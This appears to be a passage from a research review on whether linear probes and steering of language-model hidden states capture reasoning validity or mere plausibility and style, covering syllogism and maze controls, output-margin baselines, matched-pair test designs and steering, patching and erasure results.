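Whether "The door locks" is a valid conclusion depends on the premises, so a probe given only the candidate conclusion can't assess validity. Its AUROC of 0.817 must come from the sentence itself, for example from how plausible it is or whether it contains a negation. With negated conclusions, the probe reaches 0.933 from the candidate alone. Adding premises to the input hardly helps unless they are the right ones.

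The correct premises do add information, though. If the signals from the candidate and the premises were independent and normally distributed, the earlier formula for combining two AUROCs could be run backwards to estimate the contribution of the premises. With Φ(x) = 0.962 and Φ(x₁) = 0.817, it is

Φ(√(x² − x₁²)) = 0.937

The same calculation for role swaps gives 0.912. The independence assumption may well be wrong, but the calculation shows that a high score without the premises is compatible with a strong signal that depends on them.

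Including the premises raises the AUROC for role swaps by 0.32, which is too large an increase to be sampling noise even with only 46 swaps. This is the best evidence in the study that the hidden states reflect how the conclusion relates to its premises, not just how likely it sounds.

But relating them may not require deduction. True conclusions in these proofs often repeat clauses from the premises. The weather proof concludes that heavy rain occurs and temperatures drop at the airport, and both clauses appear in its conditional rules. A role swap can create a clause that appears nowhere in the premises, so a probe could detect it by matching phrases. The study's word-overlap baseline, which reached 0.759 on the main test, can't detect a change of roles if it ignores word order. A baseline that compares word sequences would be more informative. An even stricter test would use false conclusions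 like "the alarm rings" in the earlier example, which repeats a clause from the premises but doesn't follow from them.

The change across layers doesn't settle the question either. In the 0.6B model, the probe's AUROC is at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and reaches 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. Villuri and colleagues interpret this rise as a sign that the model computes a judgment. But judging plausibility also takes computation, and a probe on a single token will almost always improve after the first layers, as explained earlier. Repeating the layer-by-layer test without premises would show whether the two signals emerge at different depths.

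### Syllogisms that separate the two

Syllogisms, arguments with two premises about categories, allow researchers to vary validity and plausibility independently. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used 1,280 of them, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. The table gives an example of each combination and the accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B in judging validity, with and without written reasoning:

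| Example | Valid | Conclusion true | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | yes | yes | 100% | 99% |
| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | yes | no | 61% | 93% |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | no | yes | 68% | 87% |
| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | no | no | 98% | 100% |

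When the model answers directly, it often treats a true conclusion as a sign that the argument is valid. Writing out its reasoning removes most of this bias.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then computed difference-of-means directions for validity and plausibility from the last token before the answer. In the two models they describe in detail, the cosine between the directions was 0.48 to 0.64. The cosine between the validity direction and the directions for two unrelated concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13. A probe fitted along the validity direction would therefore also respond to plausibility. Across models and prompts, closer alignment was correlated with a stronger bias in the answers.

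Some of this alignment could come from the labels, because Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's judgments instead of their real validity. From the accuracies above, about 69% of the arguments that Qwen2.5 32B calls valid in its direct answers have a true conclusion, compared with 35% of those it calls invalid. The difference between the two group means therefore includes a difference in plausibility, even if the model represents validity and plausibility separately. This can't be the whole explanation, because written reasoning makes the groups much more balanced but doesn't significantly change the alignment.

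The layer where a probe works best doesn't distinguish validity from plausibility either. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a similar set of about 16,000 syllogisms. The probes for both properties worked best around the third quarter of the layers.

A transfer test can measure how much a probe relies on plausibility. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to recognise grammatical sentences among plausible ones and then tested them on implausible ones. Accuracy fell by 1.06 percentage points on average, so those probes hardly depend on plausibility. A validity probe could be tested the same way, by training it on syllogisms with true conclusions and testing it on syllogisms with false ones.

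### A maze where the candidate reveals nothing

Villuri and colleagues removed plausibility altogether in a second task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up". The candidate conclusion states a final position for the ant, and the model must judge whether it is correct.

Each false candidate is the true end position of another path of the same length. Suppose three paths end at (−3, 2), (1, −1) and (0, 4). Their false candidates could be (1, −1), (0, 4) and (−3, 2), in that order. Every position then appears once as true and once as false, so the candidate alone can't predict the label. A probe given only the candidate had an AUROC of 0.500, as expected.

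The 0.6B model again answered yes every time. The probe reached 0.704 on paths of two or three moves but only 0.581 on paths of four to six. The result for short paths is clean evidence that the hidden states reflect a comparison between the candidate and the instructions, but the signal is much weaker than in the logic task. A partial comparison might be enough to produce it. If the ant only moves left and up, for instance, a position to the right of the origin can be ruled out without adding up the moves.

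### What the output scores already contain

A language model scores every possible next token, and the highest-scoring token is its most likely output. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes". This difference, the margin, is a weighted sum of the final hidden state, so it works like a linear probe whose weights come from the model instead of from training on labels.

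In the logic task, the margin contains most of the signal:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 0.6B model's margin ranks the conclusions well but is above zero in every trial, so the model always answers yes. Moving the threshold from zero to a value fitted on other proof structures raises accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples has almost the same effect, mainly because it centres the margins on zero. The 8B model, by contrast, scores low because 113 of its 1,200 answers contain neither "yes" nor "no".

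Comparing the probe's 0.964 with chance-level answers therefore exaggerates what the probe adds. The probe beats the margin by 0.076 for the smallest model and by about 0.01 for the other two. On the short maze paths, however, the margin reached only 0.587 while the probe reached 0.704, so the output scores don't always contain most of the signal.

Probes on reasoning traces could be compared with the same baseline by adding a question about whether the solution is correct and using the margin between "yes" and "no". The choice of answer words matters, though. When the answers were the arbitrary letters A and B, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order.

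### From supplied conclusions to a model's own traces

Judging a supplied conclusion is different from monitoring one's own long trace. In the verification task, the model is prompted to check one short statement, and the probe uses the hidden state just before the model answers. An ordinary trace has no instruction to check the work and no marked place for a judgment.

The hidden states are the same whether or not the model wrote the text. But a model's own mistakes are unlikely to look like single edits to a clean proof, and they come after long stretches of reasoning. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states shift continuously while a model reasons in writing, and that the meaning of the text drives most of this shift. A probe trained on short proofs may therefore not work on hidden states from long traces. On Subhnil and colleagues'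 long traces, no single probe beat the length rule at finding the fatal step.

The experiments above also don't test whether validity can be judged from step averages. Zhou and colleagues use step averages but don't vary validity. Villuri and colleagues do vary it, but they use the hidden state of a single token.

### A matched-pair test for step averages

A test that combines the two could start with correct traces written by the model and plant one error in each. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) did this to test human readers. Each altered trace contained one manually verified error, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicts the problem or an earlier step.

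Suppose the error is in step k and all other steps keep their wording. With m′ for the version with the error, the difference between the trace averages is

m − m′ = (1/T) Σ (mₜ − m′ₜ), summed from t = k to T

The steps before k cancel exactly because hidden states don't depend on later text. After step k, the wording is the same in both versions, so any difference in the hidden states must come from the edited step. Measuring these differences would show how far an error spreads through a trace, which was an assumption in the earlier calculations about averaging.

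The words would have to match within each step, not just across the whole trace. In the two alarm arguments, the last sentence is longer than the second because it begins with "So". If every word and full stop is one token, "alarm" has a weight of 1/12 in the trace average when it is in the second sentence, but 1/15 when it is in the last. The trace averages of the two arguments therefore differ slightly even at layer 0, although their token averages are identical. Steps of equal length would fix this. Adding the mirror-image rule, "If the door locks, the alarm rings", would also fix it, because each word would then appear in each position equally often in valid and invalid arguments. Researchers can check the matching by running the probe at layer 0, where the AUROC should be 0.5.

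A planted error may also stand out because the model would never have written it. Swapping unedited traces between problems can avoid this. Suppose a tank holds 12 litres and loses 5 in one problem but gains 5 in the other. One trace calculates 12 − 5 = 7 and the other 12 + 5 = 17. Pairing each trace with each problem gives two correct solutions and two incorrect ones. Each trace and each problem appears once with each label, so neither the style of the trace nor the difficulty of the problem can predict the label. Even a score that adds the two has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. As in the maze, only the relation between problem and solution is informative. The traces shouldn't restate the problem, or a probe could find the mismatch by comparing words.

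The final answer needs its own control. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) gave models solutions with correct reasoning but a wrong answer line. Several 7B models then got almost every problem wrong, while a 32B model adopted the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. As with the leaks described earlier, the window should end before the answer first appears in the trace.

Pairs of traces with the same logic but different styles would show whether style alone changes the probe's score. But *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that paraphrasing part of a trace suppressed later expressions of doubt and made the final answer less accurate. A paraphrase can therefore preserve every inference and still lower the chance that the model goes on to answer correctly. If the probe's labels come from final answers, researchers should re-estimate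 that chance after the rewrite.

To find out what an ordinary correctness probe detects, researchers should train it on ordinary traces and apply it unchanged to the matched pairs. Training on the pairs would instead test whether the trace average contains any information about validity. With 200 independent pairs, the share that a probe ranks correctly has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the test can distinguish 60% from chance but not 55%.

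## Does changing the direction change the reasoning?

A matched-pair test can show what a probe detects, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the hidden states while the model writes and see whether the answers change. Their results bear on three separate claims:

1. A probe can decode information about correctness from the hidden states.
2. The model uses this information in its later computation.
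3. Changing the information improves the reasoning.

A probe can decode correctness from information the model doesn't use, and even when the model does use it, pushing the state towards "correct" can fail to improve the reasoning. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 after a correct step and 0 after an incorrect one, so a probe can decode correctness perfectly. If no later layer uses the coordinate, changing it has no effect. Now suppose the model writes "wait" and rechecks the step whenever the coordinate is 0. Setting it to 1 after an incorrect step cancels the recheck and leaves the mistake in place, so pushing the state towards "correct" makes the answers worse.

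### Steering, patching and random directions

In steering, a researcher picks a layer and a direction v, usually a probe's weights or a difference of means. At each new token, the model computes its hidden state h at that layer as usual. The researcher's code then replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

and the remaining layers continue from h′. The number α sets the strength. This changes the probe's score by α(w·v), so a large enough α can produce almost any score. The experiment tests whether the answers change too.

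A variant called erasure removes the component of h along the direction. With v̂ = v/‖v‖,

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Activation patching uses a hidden state from another text instead of a fixed direction:

1. Run the model on a source text, such as a correct trace, and save a hidden state.
2. Run it on a target text, such as an incorrect trace for the same problem.
3. At the chosen layer and token, replace the target's state with the saved one, or blend them: h′ = (1 − α)h_target + αh_source.
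4. Let the model continue, and compare its answer with the one it gives without the patch.

A patch transfers everything in the source state, including information about position and the next word. If the answer changes, we therefore can't tell which part of the state mattered.

Adding any large vector to a model's hidden states can disrupt it, so steering needs a control that adds a random direction of equal length. If each direction lowers accuracy by 5 points, the drop is not evidence of what v represents. The comparison may still be unfair, because hidden states vary mostly along a small number of directions and a random vector points almost entirely outside them, where the model may be less sensitive. A stricter control would use a difference of means computed from shuffled labels and scaled to the same length, since that vector follows the variation in real states.

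Researchers also can't tell from a probe on trace averages where to intervene. For a fixed text with T steps, adding v to every hidden state shifts the trace average by v, but so does adding Tv to the states of just one step. The two changes have the same effect on the probe's score but may affect the model very differently.

### Steering and patching with an error probe

Yuan and colleagues tried to use their probe to improve the reasoning itself. They steered with the formula

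h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe direction, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards error. Across five strengths, accuracy changed by −6 to +3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0 to +4 points for the 7B model. They give no confidence intervals for these changes, and their main text reports no random-direction control.

The formula also multiplies each state's component along ŵ by 1 − α, so it doesn't push every state towards "correct". Setting α = 1 erases the component, and larger values reverse its sign. At α = 8, which produced both the −6 and the +4, a component of 2 becomes −14 and a component of −2 becomes 14. If incorrect traces have positive components and correct ones negative, this makes incorrect traces look correct and vice versa. Subtracting the same multiple of ŵ from every state would have been a more direct test.

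Asking both models to revise their answers lowered their accuracy by 3 points. The text describes a retry for answers that the probe flags, but the table labels the condition "always retry", so the loss may come from revising every answer. When the models revised only wrong answers, accuracy rose by 1 point, so even a perfect detector would have helped very little. This suggests that the weakness is in how these models revise rather than in the probe.

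For patching, Yuan and colleagues used problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, and inserted states from a correct trace into a new attempt:

| Intervention | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with the correct trace's state | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, 30% from the correct trace | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, 50% from the correct trace | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
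| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

The half-and-half blend takes the 3B model to 0%, while full replacement leaves it at 35%. If information in the correct trace caused the harm, full replacement should do at least as much damage. More likely, the blend is a state the model never produces in normal use. If the next token is "7" in one trace and "so" in the other, the average of their states may not represent either. Yuan and colleagues also say that the patched states don't fit the surrounding computation. We can't use an intervention that breaks the computation to test whether the error signal plays a part in it.

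Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The model's rounded percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, which would make the gain two problems. That is too few to show whether changing the direction changes the model's reasoning.

Kirin tried seven ways of choosing steering directions, and none consistently improved the answers. In one test with 48 answers per condition, 23 were correct with a trained adapter, 22 with a random direction and 21 with no steering.

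### Steering away from overthinking

Liu ran a much larger test on medical exam questions. It focuses on what Liu calls overthinking, meaning wrong answers to questions the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts. These failures seem good targets for steering because the model can already produce the right answer. At the best layer, a probe separated correct traces from overthinking ones with 81.5% accuracy.

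The basic steering direction was the mean state of correct traces minus the mean state of failed ones, taken at the last token. Liu also tried probe weights, several layers at once, directions from the end of the prompt, and combinations of up to five directions. That made 29 configurations, most of them tested on 1,273 questions with Llama 3.1 8B. At a typical strength, the added vector was about 17% as long as the hidden state. The table includes the main steering results and two other kinds of intervention:

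| Intervention | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Add a direction for the detected type of failure | −0.2 |
| Add such directions at three layers | +0.2 |
| Add such directions at five layers | −1.6 |
| Add directions from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Add the direction shared by all types of failure | −12.1 |
| Erase the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Erase a random direction, average of ten | +0.3 |
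| Apply a trained nonlinear adapter | +2.8 |

The first result has a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4, so Liu can't rule out a gain of two points. But the steering was strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers when Liu reran three conditions, often towards one option. The same code also successfully steered the model's refusals, so a software error is unlikely.

The shared direction points from incorrect traces towards correct ones, yet adding it lowered performance by 12.1 points. One reason may be that the direction comes from the last token, after the answer. Like Yuan and colleagues' probe, it may describe finished answers rather than how to carry out the next step. This can't be the whole explanation, because the directions from the end of the prompt didn't reliably help either.

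Erasure provides the best evidence that the model uses the information. It turned 177 correct answers into wrong ones and 131 wrong answers into correct ones. The ten random directions had little effect on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With only ten controls, ranking the overthinking direction among them cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. Liu's p < 0.02 presumably relies on an assumption about how the effects of random directions are distributed.

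Liu offers two explanations. The failure signal may share a direction with computation the task needs, or correct reasoning may depend on the direction itself. In either case, erasing the direction damages something the model uses, so the fact that erasing it doesn't fix wrong answers doesn't show that the direction is causally irrelevant.

The nonlinear adapter, a small trained network that changes each state differently, corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong. The p-value of 0.025 for this gain is weak evidence after so many tests. If the gain is real, fixed directions may fail partly because different traces need different changes.

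### Steering that improves the answers

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* reports larger gains from changes that depend on the state of the trace. From correct training traces, the study takes the hidden state before each "Step n" marker and compresses it to a shorter vector z. The mean of these vectors at step j, μⱼ, defines an ideal trajectory. When the model solves a new problem, the method measures

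δⱼ = ‖zⱼ − μⱼ‖

and keeps a running total of these distances. If the current distance or the total passes a threshold, it moves the state towards μⱼ.

Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.44% to 83.04% on problems that took six steps and from 67.69% to 75.38% on those that took seven. These percentages match 13 more correct answers out of 171 problems and 5 more out of 65. At least 97% of the originally correct answers stayed correct, so the six-step gain is unlikely to be chance. Accuracy barely changed on problems with five steps or fewer. The main text doesn't compare the method with random changes of equal size.

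Most GSM8K traces are correct, so the ideal trajectory's average correct state at step j should be close to the average of all states at that step. Moving an unusual state towards the ideal trajectory therefore makes the state more typical, which is not the same as moving it along a correctness direction. This might repair the reasoning, but it might also keep the model in the prescribed format so that it reaches a readable answer.

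The study also used a correctness probe to decide when to intervene. If the probe predicted a wrong answer, the code inserted another "Step" marker before the model could finish. This fixed 26 of 90 incorrect traces and broke 14 correct ones, for a net gain of 0.9 points over the whole test set. Inserting the marker every time lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The probe was useful for timing the intervention, but this experiment did not add the probe's direction to the hidden states.

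Mehrafarin and Konstas achieved far larger gains with a different direction for each question. For each question, they averaged the reasoning states that gave the right answer when patched into a prompt for an immediate answer (c⁺) and those that didn't (c⁻), and combined the averages:

d = c⁺ − ½c⁻

They then rotated the last hidden state of the prompt to point along d, without changing its length. Averaged over 25 tasks, accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% for Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy with written reasoning was lower, at 69% and 77%. Rotating towards c⁻ instead lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%.

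Building d requires the right answer, so the method behind these gains couldn't solve new questions. On a multiple-choice question where B is right, c⁺ averages the states that make the model answer B, so d may contain "B" rather than anything about good reasoning. This is less likely to fully explain the gains on arithmetic problems, where the model often writes a short calculation before it answers, but d could still carry an intermediate result from the original trace.

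When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy was 46% and 50% for the two models, no better than without steering. The effect also depended on how often they rotated the state towards c⁺. Rotating it once gave 80% and 82%, but doing so at every generated token gave 6% for both.

### A direction for the answer, not for good reasoning

Steering can also change answers through a direction unrelated to reasoning quality. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the last hidden state before a model starts to reason. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The probe direction was the mean state before "yes" answers minus the mean state before "no" answers, whether or not those answers were right.

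The AUROC for predicting the answer was above 0.9 in most cases, but ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning often helped most. Cox and colleagues then added or subtracted the direction at every token the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, and more often than steering with random directions of equal length at right angles to the probe direction. The comparison matters because a model that can no longer reason and guesses between two options will flip half of its answers. Steering with the random directions leveled off at about that rate.

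A direction for "yes" and a direction for correctness would score the four possible outcomes differently:

| Right answer | Model's answer | Score for "yes" | Score for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | high | high |
| yes | no | low | low |
| no | yes | high | low |
| no | no | low | high |

If the four outcomes are equally common, an answer probe that scores as in the table has an AUROC of 0.5 for correctness. The steering experiment shows the same difference between a direction for the answer and a direction for correctness. Cox and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed "yes" answers towards "no" and "no" answers towards "yes". Both pushes made correct answers wrong. If the direction represented good reasoning, we would expect only one of them to do so.

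When steered, the model sometimes invented a premise to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The second pattern suggests that the direction can change the answer without first changing the written argument. But Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the final answer, so they may simply have pushed the model towards writing "yes" or "no". In a model trained to reason at length, steering rarely changed the answer.

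### What failed steering can prove

Yuan and colleagues conclude that their error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", and compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. The comparison explains why the probe can be accurate even if steering fails, but it doesn't show that the model makes no use of the signal. Warming a thermostat's sensor, for example, switches off the heating and makes the room colder. Someone who tried to heat the room this way would fail, even though the sensor controls the heating.

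Researchers could distinguish the two cases by pushing the signal in both directions and measuring how often the model rechecks its work, as well as its accuracy. If pushing towards "error" produces more rechecks than pushing in a control direction, the model probably uses the signal, whether or not the rechecks succeed.

Steering can also fail because the probe's weights are a poor guide to what should change. In the earlier geometry and algebra example, adding the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), to the incorrect geometry trace at (1, 2) gives (2, 1). This has the same probe score as the correct geometry trace at (3, 2), but its second coordinate has moved towards algebra. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), instead gives the correct geometry trace. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, the median cosine between the probe weights and the main direction of difference was only 0.30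 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen.

Fixed steering also has a more basic limit, because a signal that a step is wrong may not contain what should replace it. If a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/5, the signal could mark the error without containing the correct value, 1/4. Adding the same vector to every problem can't supply the different number each one needs. Question-specific directions produced large gains that disappeared when the directions were averaged, which fits this explanation.

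Failed steering doesn't show that a probe reads style, because a probe could detect invalid steps perfectly using information that no later layer needs or that comes too late to repair the mistake. Steering with a style probe could also fail, so the failure alone can't show whether a probe reads correctness or style.

Successful steering can't settle the question either, because a change of style can improve the answers. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* steered models away from states that come just before the final answer, which made them reason for longer. The direction came from positions in the trace, not from correctness labels, yet it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2%, a gain of nine problems. If steering along a correctness direction also raises accuracy, it may do so by making traces longer or by encouraging phrases that lead the model to recheck its work.

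Researchers can rule out this route by keeping the text fixed while they steer, so that steering can't change its style. The model could read matched valid and invalid arguments and judge whether each is valid, with the margin between "yes" and "no" as the outcome. Half of the questions should ask whether the argument is invalid, to rule out a simple push towards "yes". A direction that represents validity should raise the margin for "yes" on one version of the question and lower it on the other, while an answer direction like that of Cox and colleagues should move it the same way on both.
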